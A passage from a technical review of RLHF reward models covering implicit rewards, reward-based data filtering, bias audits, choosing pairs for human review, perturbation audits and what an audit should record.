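| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the results in the first two rows to how training changes implicit rewards. Raising the implicit reward of a response means making its exact words more likely, which may not raise the reward of a paraphrase and can even lower it. In a simple test, they trained models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. On paraphrased statements, the separate scores ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2 percent correctly because the models had learned to favour particular words rather than their meaning.

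The third row is a significant exception, which the researchers leave to future work. The exception didn't recur when they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, where both kinds were close to chance.

They also ruled out the explanation that implicit rewards do badly because the policy has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, yet the policy couldn't write a single correct route. A large difference in implicit reward is therefore no evidence that the policy can write the better response.

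*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, also found an implicit reward to be less accurate than an explicit reward model. The implicit reward of a Tulu 3 policy with eight billion parameters ranked 55.4 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0 percent for a Skywork reward model of the same size. The two were trained on different data, so this result is weaker evidence than the matched comparison.

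Better ranking doesn't guarantee a better policy either. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained a policy with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked it as it moved away from the reference policy. Its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. A policy trained with a separate reward model and GRPO showed no decline in win rate over the range tested, although DPO had the higher win rate while both were close to the reference policy. A developer who used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop DPO would have trained for too long.

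All these tests concern the order of responses and leave open whether implicit gaps predict vote shares.

### What each method's gap can be turned back into

Even when training reaches its optimum, recovering a vote share from the gap requires a different formula for each method. In SimPO, for example, the vote share $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sigma(\gamma + d)}{\sigma(\gamma - d)}.$$

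With a margin of 1, this formula correctly turns the earlier gap of 1.43 back into 70 percent of the vote.

In the table, the gap is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, and $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first. The table also includes three methods from earlier sections: DPO with an offset, uncertainty-normalised margins, and CDPO, which fits gaps to stated amounts of money.

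| Method | Target gap | Reading | Can the gap give a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, infinite if unanimous | Probability | Yes, through the logistic function |
| IPO with two responses | $p - \frac12$ | Probability, with a straight line as the link | Yes, by adding one half |
| IPO with more responses | Difference in average vote shares | Probability, against an average competitor | Not for the pair itself |
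| SimPO | Wider than the log-odds, infinite if unanimous | Rank-only labels with a constant margin | Yes, if the margin is known |
| DPO with an offset | Depends on votes and offsets | Strength | Only if the offsets are known |
| Uncertainty-normalised margins | Depends on votes, margins and the prompt's scale | Strength | Only if the margins and scale are known |
| CDPO | Stated amount | Strength | No |

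## Using reward differences to select data and direct human review

The formulas that convert a gap into a vote share apply to two responses to the same prompt, but a developer who filters a dataset also has to compare responses to different prompts. Suppose the accurate medical answer scores 5 and the dangerous one 1, while the correctly spelled text scores 8 and the misspelled one 6. Keeping the top half of these four responses would select both spelling texts. If both medical scores were 10 points higher, the same rule would select both medical answers, including the dangerous one. The Bradley–Terry loss is identical in the two cases because the gaps are still 4 and 2.

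Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, list the uses of reward scores that are affected by adding an arbitrary constant to all the scores for one prompt. The constant matters when a developer keeps the top fraction of a pool of responses to different prompts, or accepts every response above a single threshold. It makes no difference when the developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, or compares two policies on the same prompts.

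### What a prompt's average score is worth

The loss doesn't constrain the overall level of each prompt's scores, but a trained reward model computes that level from the text, so it may contain useful information about quality. *Poolwise* is a protocol for measuring this. A developer scores a pool of responses to many prompts with the reward model, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores (usually 30 percent), and averages the human ratings of those responses. Separately, the developer measures how often the reward model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt.

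In the first experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, which has helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They used 5,239 prompts with four responses each. For one prompt, let $r_j$ be the reward of response $j$, $h_j$ its rating and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ the error. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac14\sum_{j} e_j^2 = \frac14\sum_{j}(e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

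The first part measures errors in the differences between responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average. The researchers trained one version of the reward model on both parts, another with the average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and a third on only the first part. The table gives the results on 1,123 new prompts for models with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters.

| Prompt averages in training | Rating of kept responses, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Rating of kept responses, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
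|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the models with correct averages kept better responses than the other versions in all five training runs. The models without averages had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer who chose by that measure would have picked a worse filter. Random selection gives an average rating of 2.85. The larger model without averages still improved on this by 0.38 points, and correct averages raised the gain to 0.50.

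The researchers also trained models on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2. The larger model with correct averages kept responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for a Bradley–Terry model. This difference is harder to interpret because the first model learned from ratings and the second only from which response won. The versions with shuffled and omitted averages also learned from ratings, and the responses they kept averaged 3.14 and 3.16, respectively.

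The second experiment used six published reward models. Two small language models wrote 12 reference responses for each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. To remove the prompt levels after training, the researchers subtracted the average score of these references from the scores of the prompt's four rated responses. This kept the order of the responses to each prompt but changed which 454 responses made the top 30 percent across all prompts.

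| Reward model | Training labels | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Preferences | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Preferences | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | Preferences | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
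| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. All six reward models selected worse responses after the subtraction. The two Skywork models' selections worsened the most, although their preference labels gave them no direct information about prompt levels. One likely reason is that a feature such as a factual error lowers a response's score on any prompt. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings is between prompts, so some prompts have better responses than others. Subtracting the averages reduced the number of responses selected from the prompts with better responses.

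The loss also appeared on other tasks. When prompts contained instructions that a program can check, the share of selected responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. In news summarization, the selected responses covered less of the required content for five of the six. Two Claude models that rated responses directly lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer.

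However, reward models also score responses to some prompts higher than others for reasons unrelated to quality. In HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly differ from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores. Of 17 published models, 15 gave clearly lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated these responses about the same as the others. Filtering by raw score may therefore leave a developer with too few long prompts.

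It is also unclear how much the final model benefits from better data selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train policies on data filtered either by raw scores or by scores with the prompt averages removed, and found no difference between the policies. The test was weak because, for one set of policies, the judge models gave the same verdict in both response orders on at most 27 percent of prompts.

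A fixed threshold is riskier than a fixed fraction because the share of responses it keeps also depends on the dataset. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2. A developer who wants to keep a certain share of responses, or block a certain share of bad ones, should set the threshold again for each new data source.

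One remedy is to train the reward model on labels that fix the reward's absolute level. *WildReward* does this with 186,000 examples from real conversations. A language model read each user's next message and sorted the user's reaction to the previous response into one of four levels, from rejection to satisfaction. The reward is the expected level, so it lies between 1 and 4, and an error in the level raises the loss. In the paper's own test, these rewards separated welcome from unwelcome responses across different prompts better than those of several Bradley–Terry models. In the *Poolwise* test, though, the responses selected by the *WildReward* model had an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the other six reward models. User satisfaction and annotators' ratings may depend on different qualities of a response.

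### Comparing gaps between reward models

The loss also doesn't support comparing the average gaps of two reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) audits 27 models for social bias. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a technician. Averaged over occupations, the absolute gap between the female and male versions was 26.975 for the reward model Eurus and 0.002 for ArmoRM.

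Ghazaryan and Dönmez explain that each model has its own scale, which depends on how its developers trained it. The gaps therefore don't show that Eurus is 13,000 times as biased. If its gap of 27 were a log-odds, it would mean that people prefer one pronoun by 500 billion to one. When the researchers rescored identical sentences with a different batch size, which only changes rounding errors, up to 20 percent of the pronoun choices changed. Eurus was among the models with the most changes, so even a gap of 27 can be about as large as its numerical noise.

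They therefore counted how often each version won. Eurus favoured the female version in about 65 percent of pairs. Skywork favoured the male version in about 73 percent, although its average absolute gap was only 1.25. Comparing average gaps would have wrongly ranked Eurus as more consistently biased than Skywork. *RewardBench 2* (2025) handles the same problem by converting scores into ranks on each prompt and then averaging the ranks.

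Counting wins removes the scale, but it treats a gap of 0.001 the same as a gap of 10. A developer who needs the sizes of the gaps can divide each model's gaps by their standard deviation on a shared set of pairs. If the standard deviation is 10 for one model and 0.1 for another, gaps of 5 and 0.05 both become 0.5. This puts the gaps in a common unit but doesn't turn them into probabilities or values. To compare predicted votes, the developer would have to fit a temperature for each model on the same votes.

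### What a small gap can mean

Developers also use gaps to decide which pairs people should check, and it makes sense to start with the small ones. *WildReward* measures how well this works on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, where the reward model ranks 77 to 78 percent of pairs correctly, depending on its size. About half of the pairs have a gap above 0.2, and the model ranks 87 percent of those correctly, so its accuracy on the other half must be between 67 and 70 percent. Reviewers who made no mistakes would catch about 70 percent of all the errors by checking that other half, compared with 50 percent if they checked a random half.

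The paper reports a calibration error of 2.76 percent after a fitted correction, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. This supports using the corrected gap to estimate the chance that the reward model agrees with the benchmark. But the benchmark has one correct answer per pair, so the result doesn't show how people's votes would split. The threshold of 0.2 also applies only to this reward model, whose scores run from 1 to 4. In a Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 would predict that the higher-scoring response gets 55 percent of the votes.

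A small gap can have three causes, and more labels help in different ways.

| Cause | What several reviewers would do | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are about equally good | Call it a tie, or change their answers when asked again | Accept either response and spend no more on the pair |
| People want different things | Give firm but opposite answers | Record the vote share, or offer users a choice |
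| The reward model doesn't understand the task | Agree on a winner, if they have the right expertise | Correct the choice and train on similar pairs |

A developer who assumes that every small reward gap is a near-tie will throw away the most useful training pairs. Treating all small gaps as model errors wastes experts' time on labelling pairs where neither preference is correct.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to distinguish unfamiliar pairs from close ones. Their reward model reads both responses together and outputs a log-odds $g$. It also calculates $u$, which is at least 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. The final gap is $g/u$. A gap of 0.5 could come from a close but familiar pair, with $g = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, or from a less familiar one, with $g = 0.75$ and $u = 1.5$. They send a pair to a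 stronger judge when $u$ is high, whatever the gap is. They argue that a better judge can make up for a lack of training data but can't remove real disagreement between people.

They predict the gap directly because single scores make uncertainty hard to measure. Suppose two reward models agree on every gap, but one scores every response to a certain prompt 10 points higher. The difference in scores looks like high uncertainty, even though the models predict the same votes. A developer with several ordinary reward models can avoid this problem by measuring how much the gaps vary across models, rather than the scores.

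Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference and used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before answering, as the stronger judge. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was 87.3 percent accurate. Sending the 9.2 percent of pairs with the highest $u$ to the judge raised accuracy to 89.2 percent, compared with 87.5 percent when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. On RM-Bench, sending the 44 percent of pairs with the highest $u$ raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for random pairs. The judge alone scored 92.3 percent on RewardBench and 88.1 percent on RM-Bench.

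This is good evidence that unfamiliar pairs are worth checking, but the researchers compared their method only with random selection. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it works better than selecting the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding the answers to the training data, but they didn't test this.

The judge names only a winner or a tie, so to use its answer in training, the researchers turn a win into a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The new reward gap is 4.6 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 6.9 if it is 0.001. The developer, not the judge, therefore sets the size of the gap, which is a problem because the size matters in the reinforcement learning that follows. Policies trained with uncertainty-based checks improved slightly more than those trained with random checks.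 On Arena-Hard, for example, the policy won 29.8 percent of comparisons when the judge checked 18 percent of pairs by uncertainty, 28.5 percent when it checked a similar number at random, and 28.1 percent when it checked none.

### Choosing 100 pairs to review

A small gap suggests the reward model could easily be wrong, but it doesn't measure how much an error would matter. If more people notice a misspelling than recognise dangerous medical advice, the pair of responses that differ in spelling has the larger gap, although an error on the medical pair would be far worse.

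Suppose a reward model has picked one response as better in each of 1,000 pairs, and reviewers have time to check 100. Assume that the reward gap for each pair gives the correct probability that the model chose wrong, and that reviewers correct every error they see. Costs use the same scale as Whitfill and Slocum's illustration.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Gap | Chance that the choice is wrong | Cost of an error |
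|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ways to word a greeting | 400 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Complete and incomplete recipe | 300 | 2.2 | 10% | 10 |
| Accurate and dangerous medical advice | 200 | 3.5 | 3% | 100 |
| Correct and misspelt text | 100 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.2 |

On the probability reading, the pairs with the smallest gaps have the most errors, so a developer who wants to correct as many choices as possible should review the greetings. On the strength reading, errors matter most where the gaps are largest, which is a reason to review the spelling pairs. A developer could also combine the readings by multiplying the gap by the chance of error, $d\,\sigma(-d)$. This product peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and in the example it is highest for the recipes.

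| Rule for choosing 100 pairs | Pairs reviewed | Expected corrections | Cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | Greetings | 40 | 8 |
| Largest gap | Spelling | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gap times chance of error | Recipes | 10 | 100 |
| Random choice | A mixture | 20 | 93 |
| Separate cost estimate times chance of error | Medical advice | 3 | 300 |

Reviewing the smallest gaps corrects the most choices but prevents less than a tenth as much harm as random review. The best rule is to estimate the chance of error from the gap and the harm of an error from another source, such as a list of sensitive topics, an annotator's grade or a stated amount of money. The harm estimate can be rough. Even if the developer valued the medical errors at 40 instead of 100, reviewing them would still prevent more harm than reviewing the recipes.

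On the rank-only reading, the size of a reward gap is no reason to check one pair before another. A developer who accepts only this reading should review a random sample or choose pairs by topic.

All the rules that use the estimated chance of error can miss severe mistakes that the reward model makes confidently. Anthropic's reward model made such a mistake when it scored a fluent but wrong answer above an honest admission of ignorance. If such a pair has a gap of 8 in the wrong direction, the estimated chance of error is 0.03 percent, so the pair goes to the bottom of the review list.

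Some of the budget should therefore go to random pairs on sensitive topics, whatever their reward differences. But random checks often miss rare errors. If one medical pair in 100 has a confident error, 100 random checks of medical pairs have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10 percent. Even when 100 checks find no errors, the true rate could easily be as high as 3 percent. To find rarer errors, a developer has to search for them deliberately, for example by writing fluent answers that contain a dangerous mistake.

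### Testing altered inputs

Another way to find confident errors is to change the text in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests ten such changes. Five alter the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five alter the responses: synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

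For each pair, they apply the logistic function to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and they call the result the model's confidence. The test then has three steps:

1. Subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it.
2. Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size.
3. Flip the signs of the drops at random many times, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. This gives a p-value.

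A correction for multiple tests limits the share of false alarms across the ten changes. A reward model fails on a change if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a threshold the developer chooses.

The method can detect a problem before the reward model changes which response it prefers. If a username in the prompt lowers the model's confidence on many pairs from 0.95 to 0.75, pair accuracy stays the same, but the model is responding to something irrelevant.

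Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on the chat questions in RM-Bench. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and a random username significantly lowered the confidence of 12. Changes to the responses generally had larger effects than changes to the prompt. The researchers suggest that reward models rely too much on particular words. This explanation is plausible for synonyms, but translation can also remove some of the difference in quality between two responses.

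The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so a larger drop can have a smaller effect size. An average drop of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 1 point gives an effect size of 1, while an average drop of 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 gives 0.25. The scale of the rewards also affects how far confidence falls. Halving a gap from 2 to 1 lowers the confidence by 15 points, but halving a gap from 8 to 4 lowers it by less than 2. A reward model with very large gaps can therefore seem robust because the logistic function is nearly flat at large values. Fitting a temperature first would make the comparison between reward models fairer.

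To test whether the audit predicts the results of training, the researchers chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They used each one to train a policy with PPO on ordinary text and another on altered text, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against the one trained on ordinary text, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes this correlation stronger than in a random group, and the audit and the training used the same chat data. The result is still useful evidence that the audit finds weaknesses that matter in training. It doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy overall, because GPT-5 only compared policies trained with the same reward model.

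### What an audit should record

A reward gap of 2 could be a forecast that one response will get 88 percent of the votes, a difference between two grades, or a number with no fixed unit. To interpret it, later users need to know how the developers produced and tested it.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The question that annotators answered | "Which is more helpful?" and "Which is less harmful?" can have opposite answers |
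| The number of votes per pair and of people voting | One vote can't show how opinion splits on a pair |
| The loss, with any margin or smoothing | With a margin of 1 on every vote, a gap of 1.43 means a 70 percent vote, not 81 percent |
| The scale: the standard deviation of gaps on a named set of pairs, any fitted temperature, and any shift of prompt averages | Typical gaps can differ between models by a factor of thousands |
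| The test population: the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the input format | A threshold or calibration curve may not hold for other text |
| The results on the trained policy's own responses | Training changes what the reward model has to score |

*WildReward* shows how much the labels can matter. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers removed about 572 of these complaints from the training labels. The correction affected only 0.3 percent of the data, but it raised the share of test pairs in which their smaller reward model favoured the correct refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. The model's accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. The same reward difference between an answer and a refusal would therefore mean something different before and after the correction.

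Reward scores also depend on the input format. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, between 9 and 32 percent of the choices in the pronoun test changed, depending on the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that leaving out the earlier turns of a conversation moved the score of the last response by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. An audit should therefore keep the exact text the reward model received, including any instructions the software adds.

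The last entry in the table requires new votes. Suppose that before training, the first response won 88 percent of the votes in pairs with a gap of about 2, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. After training, the developer collects 100 votes on pairs of the new policy's responses with the same gap, one vote per pair, and the first response wins only 62. The standard error is about 5 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 4.1 would correct the forecast for these pairs, since it gives the log-odds of 62 percent. But the developer should also read the 38 pairs in which the second response won, because a temperature doesn't change which response gets the higher reward, even when that ranking is wrong.
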